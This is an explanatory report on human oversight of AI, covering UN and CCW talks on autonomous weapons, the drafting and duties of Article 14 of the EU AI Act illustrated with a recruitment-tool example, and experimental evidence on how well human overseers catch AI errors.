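The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, but they do not bind states. Resolution 78/241 of December 2023 asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views, and he reported in July 2024. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student debates, reprints part of his report. Another resolution in December 2024 led to consultations in New York in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging states to negotiate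 an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

Three weeks later the CCW's parties met in Geneva for their review conference. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a result within a year. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical also discusses weapons, had urged states to act quickly.

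On 21 November the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had called in 2023 for binding rules by 2026, but the new mandate does not commit anyone to having them by 2028.

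### Outside the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who carries out the activity. The preamble justifies this partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The general laws of war apply to commanders who use drones, but there is still no treaty devoted to autonomous weapons.

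The strongest ethical wording therefore concerns decisions outside the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. That duty, in Article 14 of the Act, covers a recruitment tool that ranks applicants but not a military drone that chooses a target. The specific texts that apply to the drone are UNESCO's sentence on life and death, the non-binding Geneva report and any directive its own government has issued. However, the exclusion depends on how the technology is used. If the drone's maker sells the same recognition software to a police force, the Act covers that use, and its duties of human oversight can apply.

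## The human oversight article of the EU AI Act, 2019–2024

The legal duty that covers the recruitment tool took the EU about five years to write. When the European Commission adopted an AI strategy in 2018, it did not envisage a new regulation. According to the legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, it changed course because its expert group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded binding rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The expert group had just made human oversight one of the requirements in its ethics guidelines, so the Commission could draw on that principle when it began to draft.

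### The White Paper's four examples

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that outlined what a regulation might require and gave four examples of human oversight. A person could review each output before it took effect, for instance when an authority refuses social security benefits. The output could take effect at once, with a human review available afterwards, as when software turns down a credit card application. A person could watch the system in operation and shut it down, as the occupant of a driverless car could with a stop button. Or designers could build limits into the system, so that a driverless car, for example, stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

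In these examples, the form of oversight depended on the decision. A benefit claimant would get human review before a refusal, and a credit card applicant only afterwards. The White Paper also treated recruitment as always high-risk, so a reader in 2020 might have expected the regulation to specify which form of oversight a job applicant would get.

Article 14 of the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 instead listed what overseers must be able to do, but mostly did not specify when they must do it. The stop button became a general requirement. Human review before an output takes effect became compulsory only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The built-in limits moved to the preamble, and no article gave people a right to human review afterwards, although the GDPR already did in some cases.

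Smuha describes the AI Act as product safety legislation at heart, because it treats AI systems as products that must meet common European safety rules. This largely explains the new approach, since a manufacturer can build a stop button but can't decide how a benefits office handles its claims. It also explains why Article 14 hardly mentions the people the system judges, whereas the GDPR gives them a right of their own.

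### What the Council and Parliament changed

The oversight rules changed at each stage of the legislative process. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament's vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

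| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well overseers understand the system | "fully" | no adverb | "sufficiently" | "properly" |
| Who oversees | Competence, training and authority, in the preamble only | Competence, training and authority, as a duty of the user | AI literacy, support and authority | Competence, training, authority and support, as a duty of the deployer |
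| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar | The same | Halt in a safe state, unless stopping adds risk | Halt in a safe state |
| Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm | Two people confirm separately, with an exception for police and borders | Two competent, trained people with authority confirm | Two such people confirm separately, with the exception |

The word "fully" set a standard that probably nobody could meet. The developers of a large statistical model don't fully understand it themselves, so a recruiter certainly won't. The Act requires providers to enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. A recruiter therefore needs to know that the software marks down gaps in employment, but not how it calculates the penalty. This duty is more realistic but vaguer, since somebody has to decide which limitations are relevant,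 and that will usually be the provider, at least at first. The proposal also called for overseers to be able to detect and address signs of malfunction "as soon as possible". The Act keeps this provision without the deadline.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a working paper from its presidency, gives reasons for two further changes. The Commission had listed the overseer's abilities with the qualifier "as appropriate to the circumstances", and the presidency added "and proportionate" so that the technical requirements would not be "too excessive". The presidency also wanted to clarify that these requirements fall on the provider. The Commission's version required the oversight measures to enable the overseers, while the presidency's version, which was kept, requires the provider to supply the system in such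 a way that overseers can do what the article lists. This makes the provider's duty clearer, but the duty now concerns what an overseer, such as a recruiter, could do with the system, and much less what she does with it.

Parliament tried to make the requirement stricter. The proposal required systems to be designed so that they "can be effectively overseen" by people. Parliament deleted "can", which would have made providers responsible for whether oversight was effective, but the final text restored it. Parliament also wanted to list decisions based solely on automated processing among the risks that oversight must address, and the final text does not include this.

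The European Parliament's most ambitious amendment would have made "human agency and oversight" one of several general principles for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Negotiators moved the principles to the preamble, which is not binding. The ethical principle of 2019 thus became a legal duty only for a list of uses. A firm that sells a chatbot for film recommendations, for example, has no such duty under the Act. Negotiators also reduced the maximum fine for most breaches from the proposed €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover to €15 million or 3 per cent.

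The Commission had mentioned the overseers' competence, training and authority only in the preamble. The Council made them a duty in the binding text for the organisation that uses the system. Parliament added the word "support". It also replaced "user" with "deployer", as the amendments printed beside the Commission's text on EUR-Lex show. The new term makes it clearer that the duty belongs to the employer and not to the recruiter who operates the system.

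### A duty about design

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the law as amended in July 2026 and marks no change to this article. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) is a legal study of the 2021 wording, which is close to the current text. The ranking tool's interface might need to show the applicant's file next to the score, since a recruiter who sees only scores has nothing to check them against.

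The phrase "in use" can be read in two ways. Baum and Laux distinguish the provider's point of view, from which a system is running from its first deployment until its withdrawal, from the deployer's, from which it is running only while it processes inputs and produces outputs. Suppose the head of personnel reviews the week's rankings every Friday. For the software firm, the review takes place while the tool is in use, but for the employer it takes place between uses, after the rejections have gone out. Whether a provider may rely on Friday reviews alone therefore depends partly on whose point of view applies, which the article does not specify.

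The next paragraph states the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers risks from proper use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as good data and accuracy. Of the two reasons for requiring oversight, this is the one about outcomes. Someone who believes that an applicant is owed a human judgement could answer that human dignity is a fundamental right in the EU's Charter, so a rejection by machine alone is one of the harms that the paragraph covers. The article's wording gives this argument little support, because a risk can be minimised and traded against cost.

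The third paragraph requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This wording came largely from Parliament and makes "proportionate" somewhat more specific. Price is not one of the listed factors, so a provider can't justify thin measures simply by pointing out that its product is cheap.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either type may be enough by itself. In the recruitment tool, a built-in measure might prevent the recruiter from sending a batch of rejections until she has opened a sample of the files. A measure for the deployer might be advice in the manual to open a sample, which a busy recruiter may not follow. A provider that relies on the manual would have to argue that this advice is commensurate with the risk of wrongly rejecting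 people for work, and an authority could disagree.

### Five abilities

The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the recruitment example, the recruiter must be able to do the following.

The person overseeing a hiring tool must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. She might need to know that the developers tested it mostly on office jobs, and to have a way to notice that every applicant from one college has dropped to the bottom of the ranking since the last update.

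The recruiter must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names, especially where a system makes recommendations for decisions that people take. The duty is to make this awareness possible, not to reduce the bias. A provider might print a warning above the ranking, or hide each score until the recruiter has recorded her own view. The second design would presumably better protect applicants from a recruiter who trusts the system too much, but the article does not explicitly require it.

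The recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 could be an estimated probability of success in the job, a position among the 400 applicants or a share of matching keywords. If she mistakes a share of keywords for a probability, she will reject people for the wrong reason, however conscientious she is.

The person overseeing the tool must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The software firm can build in this option, but the employer has to let her use it. Staff at the Polish employment offices had such a power on paper, but some local managers discouraged them from using it.

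Finally, she must be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. Parliament added the safe-state wording, which makes sense for a machine that could injure someone if it stopped mid-movement. For recruitment software, a safe state would presumably mean that the letters stay in the queue and no application lapses while the tool is off.

All five are abilities, and Article 14 does not oblige the recruiter to exercise any of them. Recital 73 of the preamble adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. It should also have mechanisms to guide the overseer on "if, when and how to intervene". Such guidance would help a recruiter who has a stop button but does not know what would justify pressing it. But the recital qualifies nearly every demand with "as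 appropriate".

### Two people for a match

For remote biometric identification, the fifth paragraph adds the Act's one general requirement of a human in the loop. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a stadium might use cameras to compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned supporters, if data protection law allows it. When the system reports a match, two members of staff must each compare the pictures before anyone turns the visitor away.

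The Council's presidency added "separately" in 2022 to make the two-person check effective. If the second employee sees that a colleague has already clicked "confirmed", she is as tempted to agree as she would be with a machine. Recital 73 makes the check easier to satisfy by allowing the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its log. The recital does not mention whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

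The Act makes a large exception to the two-person check, which does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and one would expect much of the demand for this technology to come from them. A government that finds the second check too slow can pass a law exempting its own police, so the rule protects suspects less reliably than banned supporters.

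The suspect has other safeguards. Article 5 prohibits the police from using live remote identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding certain victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Under Article 5(3), each permitted use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, although in urgent cases the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. When the police search recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person, Article 26 generally requires authorisation within 48 hours, and it prohibits untargeted searches. Both articles also prohibit the police from making decisions that adversely affect someone's legal position "based solely on the output" of the system. At least one person must therefore play a real part in any such decision, even where national law has removed the requirement for a second person to verify the match.

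The legislature barred police from basing a decision solely on a face recognition system's output, but it wrote no such rule for employers. This may be because Article 22 of the GDPR already covered employers, or because a product safety law is a poor place for such a rule. Either way, the rule's absence from Article 14 looks deliberate.

### The 400 applicants under the Act

The oversight requirement applies to the recruitment tool only if the tool counts as high-risk. Annex III lists such tools, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that improve the result of work a person has already completed, do preparatory work for an assessment, or perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one format. It also covers systems that detect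 departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as they are not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

The last case might cover a tool that checks a recruiter's finished shortlist against her past choices. But a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automatically processing their personal data. A tool that scores 400 applicants does this, so its provider can't avoid the duties by describing the scores as merely preparatory.

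Once the duties apply, after the postponement in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they fall on the two companies as follows.

| Stage | Software firm (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Design the tool so that a recruiter can oversee it effectively, and build in or identify oversight measures (Article 14) | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
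| Information | Supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and the oversight measures (Article 13) | Follow the instructions and tell applicants that the tool is in use (Article 26) |
| During use | Follow the tool's performance after sale (Article 72) | Monitor the tool, report risks and suspend use if necessary, keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| After a decision | Correct a tool that breaches the Act (Article 20) | Explain the decision to an affected applicant who asks (Article 86) |

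The instructions for use connect the two columns. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their minimum contents, including the accuracy the provider measured in tests, the circumstances that may lead to risks, the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate, and the human oversight measures. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system as instructed. A sentence in the software firm's manual can thus become a legal duty for the employer. The strength of that duty depends on how specific the sentence is. An inspector can check compliance with "Recruiters should open the file of every applicant whom the tool places just below the cut-off", but not with "human review is recommended".

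Article 26 otherwise lets the employer decide how to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Before using the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, the employer must tell them and their representatives.

The employer in the example would probably not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe how they will implement human oversight and notify the authority of the assessment's results. A public hospital that ranks applicants for nursing posts would have to do this, while a supermarket chain using the same software would not. Parliament had wanted nearly all deployers of listed high-risk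 systems to carry out the assessment. Since the applicants face the same software, the difference reflects what the legislature was willing to impose on private companies more than any difference in risk.

### If the recruiter approves every ranking unread

If the recruiter opens the list, reads no files and approves all 390 rejections in four minutes, she has not breached the AI Act, because the Act places no duty on her personally. She may have breached her employment contract. An inspector would need to ask whether the software firm, the employer or both made it likely that she would approve the rejections without reading the files.

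The firm's position depends largely on its interface. If the screen shows only names and scores, with a single button marked "accept all", the firm will struggle to argue that its tool "can be effectively overseen". It can't simply blame the recruiter for misusing the tool, because Article 14 covers foreseeable misuse, which under the preamble includes uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Approving a long list without reading it is highly predictable. If the tool instead displays each file, explains what the score means and warns against over-reliance, the firm has a much better defence, even though the applicants received the same letters.

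If the manual told recruiters to open a sample of files and nobody had set up a way to ensure they did, the employer probably breached its duty to use the tool according to the instructions. If it gave the recruiter one afternoon for 400 applications, it arguably did not give her the "necessary support", although the Act does not define support or mention time. If her manager treated every override as a mistake, she lacked authority in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough to document oversight. A chart would show who the recruiter reports to, but not how much time she had to review the applications.

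In the hardest case, both companies did well. The tool is clear, the recruiter is trained, she has time and nobody discourages her from disagreeing, but she still approves everything unread. The employer must monitor how the tool operates, and a manager who looks at the record might notice the four minutes. But the Act specifies the contents of logs in detail only for remote biometric identification, where they must identify the people who verified each match. For a recruitment tool, the provider largely decides whether the log shows how long a file was open. An employer with a bare log could miss the problem for years without clearly breaching the Act. The rejections may still count as solely automated under data protection law, which would give the applicant some rights despite the gap in the AI Act.

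A breach of the provider's duties under Article 14 or the deployer's under Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's annotated copy of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small software firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The firm that designed the "accept all" button may thus risk a much smaller fine than the customer who relied on it. The highest fines, €35 million or 7 per cent, apply to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, which include unlawful live face recognition by police.

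The rejected applicant gets none of this money. She can complain to the national market surveillance authority, and under Article 86 she can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human took part in the decision. To explain truthfully, the employer in the example would have to admit that the score determined the result. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a second decision by someone who has read her file.

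### No measure of the overseer

The Act requires providers to test and declare the accuracy of a high-risk system, but not of the person who oversees it or of the two together. An employer could learn from the manual that the tool agrees with expert panels in 85 per cent of cases and never find out whether its recruiters correct the other 15 per cent, ignore them or add mistakes of their own. The Act also sets no minimum time per case, maximum number of cases per overseer or expected rate of disagreement with the system.

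There are fair reasons for the Act not to set a fixed review time. A doctor checking an image and a recruiter checking a CV need different amounts of time, so a fixed number of minutes would be too short for some reviews and longer than necessary for others. EU product laws also usually state a goal and leave the figures to standards. The standard for this part of the Act was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

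Attempts to turn Article 14 into checks have mostly covered the product and the paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into things an assessor can verify. It lists seven for human oversight, including whether an operator can take control at any time, whether the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and whether the logs are tamper-evident. It classifies all seven as controls, its term for assurance about processes, and none as tests, which gather evidence from the system in action. The employer whose recruiter approved everything unread could pass most of them. The paper also describes Article 14 as requiring that "ultimate responsibility remains with human operators", but the article never assigns responsibility to the overseer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human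 Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) warns that checklists are simple but potentially ineffective.

The Act also contains no general rule that a human must take the decision. Article 14 would allow the recruitment software to send all 390 rejections by itself, provided that somebody can watch and intervene effectively. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published in the law journal In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. The overseer only ensures that the results stay within a defined level of parity and does not examine individual decisions. This oversight would not help an employee whose rise was unfairly low for reasons unrelated to parity.

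Baum and Laux regard the missing rule as a strength, arguing that a well-prepared overseer who stands outside the decision may protect people better than a formal approver does. In their view, Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, concerns only whether a human was present in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether the human was effective. In addition to the independent review of overall results, they suggest a layer that checks compliance with the law, so that nobody is the only safeguard against their own habits.

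This is persuasive about the rubber-stamping recruiter, who is present but useless, but it is too generous to Article 14. That article concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively, and Parliament tried and failed to remove the word "can". Article 26 contains the duty to appoint capable overseers, and neither article sets a result that overseers must achieve. Baum and Laux concede part of this. Their definition requires an overseer to be able to reduce risks "substantially", but they say that setting a threshold is difficult because there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

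Their reading also addresses only the concern about outcomes. An applicant who wanted a person to consider her application would have to rely on data protection law, where she would face the dispute over the word "solely".

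## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Psychologists studied how well people supervise machines long before the AI Act mentioned automation bias. Their early studies were mostly of pilots and industrial plant operators.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to supervise, so the supervisor loses the practice needed when the machine fails. Later experimenters divided the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A recruiter would make an error of omission if she missed a misread CV because the software raised no alarm, and an error of commission if she rejected a good applicant because the software gave him a low score.

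Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and traced both errors to the way people divide their limited attention. Experts and novices both made them, and training and instructions did not prevent them. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1999 that people trust a machine more when it is accurate, and that this trust makes them less likely to detect its failures. If they are right, each improvement to the ranking tool could make its remaining mistakes harder for the recruiter to see.

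Research on courts and clinics found that people can err by relying on an algorithm too much or too little. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, participants in one experiment anchored on an algorithm's risk score, which didn't make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky followed a risk tool's recommendations for a while, then gradually returned to their earlier practices.

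### Checking the work of a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people an AI agent that writes and edits programs, and controlled which errors it made. Each participant had the agent write six short functions in Python. In two tasks its code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two, the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality.

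Participants readily noticed the failures that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They left the other 43 in code they submitted as finished, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though these groups had only seven and six members. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so practice in delegating work does not seem to teach people to check it.

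A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came right after a task in which the check had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but it fits what one regular AI user told the researchers in earlier interviews: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

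Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't show that taking longer improves checking, because repairing a defect also takes time. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect (62 per cent against 43), which would fit with reading and thinking. An employer who counted keystrokes to monitor reviewers could easily penalise the careful ones. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

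Changing how these tools present an agent's work may not be enough to help people catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on the record of steps that an agent leaves for its user. People who read the usual long record missed small but consequential errors. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

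### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The experiment closest to the case of the 400 applicants comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict these results from an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "fair" models used only this information. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and came to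 favour men strongly and Germans somewhat.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose better.

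Human overseers were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. This suggests that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a news article about the project.

The professionals often did not follow the software's recommendations. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the favoured one only about 55 per cent of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, therefore attributes their behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

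The AI's advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, the conference paper reports a bias against women and Italians, while the full report finds that the gender preference reversed among male deciders. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals thus followed some of the generic AI's discriminatory advice and overrode some of the fair AI's advice to suit their own preferences.

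Overriding the AI also cost them money. The table shows the average result for the applicants they chose and for those the AI recommended.

| | Deciding alone | With fair AI | With generic AI | Fair AI's own picks | Generic AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

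The gap probably overstates how good the software was. The researchers trained and validated the models on the same 528 applicants without keeping a separate group for a final test, which they acknowledge may make the models look more reliable than they would be with new people. In the hiring task, the applicants the fair AI picked solved an average of 61.2 sums, compared with 61 for all applicants, so a recruiter who ignored its advice lost little.

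The professionals also seem to have had little insight into their own behaviour. Those with the discriminatory AI rated it no less fair than the others rated the fair one, although the researchers had told them what it was. People who said they relied on the AI did not follow it more often. Together with the programmers' confidence, this is a reason to distrust any assessment of oversight that consists of asking the overseers how well it is working.

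In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they approached such decisions. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and some said they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, preprint, 26 October 2026) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence. It pools 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and compares humans and AI working together with each working alone.

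The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of those without it. The combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. On the same assumption, its average result was better than only about 36 per cent of the results from the stronger of the two. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20.

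Vaccaro and her colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) confirms that their analysis covered 106 experimental studies and 370 effect sizes. Combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.64 over people alone, but a loss of 0.23 against the better of people or AI alone. In one example, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, but the AI alone did better than either. *Humanwashing* reports that the losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something showed gains. It also reports losses where the AI was better than people and gains where it was not.

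The finding that combinations usually fall short of the better party is therefore fairly robust, but it doesn't settle whether to add an overseer. Many of the experiments did not involve oversight, since drafting a text with a chatbot counts as much as checking a chatbot's decisions. The average loss also mixes cases where the human alone did better than the AI with cases where the AI did better. An employer who already uses the software needs to know only whether adding a recruiter improves on the software alone. The loss rests on 171 comparisons, against 1,955 for the gain, because few researchers test the AI by itself. The results also varied enormously between experiments.

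The 2026 analysis itself relied on AI agents, which searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check and not a formal reliability study. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions at the first screening and 83 per cent at the full reading. It found no wrong figures in 30 papers. The researchers concede that models from different companies may still make similar errors.

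Some teams do beat the best AI available to them. In a question-answering experiment described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly on their own and 81.7 per cent when they could consult AI systems. Choosing the best of each team's AI systems for every question would have scored about three quarters. Participants gave an answer that differed from both AI responses only 7.7 per cent of the time. They did well because they usually knew when to drop their own wrong answer, and only rarely because they found a correct answer that both systems had missed.

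### How a reviewer can add errors

A reasonably careful reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones, about the share of silent defects that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, which leaves 300 errors. She also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 right outputs, an assumed figure, which adds 285 errors. The total rises from 500 to 585.

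To avoid adding errors, she would have to overturn no more than 200 of the 9,500 right outputs, or about 2.1 per cent. More generally, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *f* the share of right outputs she overturns, she reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). Here there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so she has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. She changes 40 per cent of wrong outputs and 3 per cent of right ones, which makes her only about 13 times as likely.

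The same reviewer has a very different effect on systems of different quality:

| Wrong outputs out of 10,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review | Break-even overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 | 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 0.4% |

An overseer with these habits helps only if the system is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why human-AI combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. Someone who overturns right and wrong outputs equally often helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The JRC's professionals came close to this, since they rejected even the AI's clearest recommendations almost half the time and earned no more than those who decided alone.

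The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose the 500 errors are all wrongful rejections, and the 285 errors the reviewer adds are invitations to unsuitable people. The employer then holds 285 wasted interviews to give 200 people a fair chance. If a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wasted interview, the review is worth it, leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time. Applicants and the personnel department might well disagree about that ratio.

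Another way to improve the result is to send her only the doubtful cases. If half of the 500 errors were among the 1,000 outputs the system was least certain about, she would correct 100 of those 250 errors and add only about 22, and the total would fall to roughly 420. But people may perform worst on these cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Participants who saw the model's answers did much better where it was right but gained nothing meaningful where it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

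People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern. This is evidence for giving the recruiter software that hides the score until she has recorded her own view, at least for applicants the software is uncertain about.

### Who takes the blame

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green offered an explanation for why organisations keep appointing overseers if they miss most errors and add others. After surveying policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, he argued that these policies depend on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do the job, and that the evidence suggests they can't. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions therefore gives people only superficial protection.

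Green thought the policies could even do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that would be hard to defend on its own if an official makes the final decision. *Humanwashing* quotes his conclusion that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". He proposed instead that an agency first justify using the algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works, and then get democratic approval.

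His argument is strongest where a system is considered acceptable because a human is present. It is weaker against the AI Act, which does not rely on oversight alone. But the Act still relies on overseers to catch what its other requirements miss, and the experiments give little reason to expect a single recruiter checking results on a screen to do so.

Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" (2019) describes what happens to that recruiter when something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, though she had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

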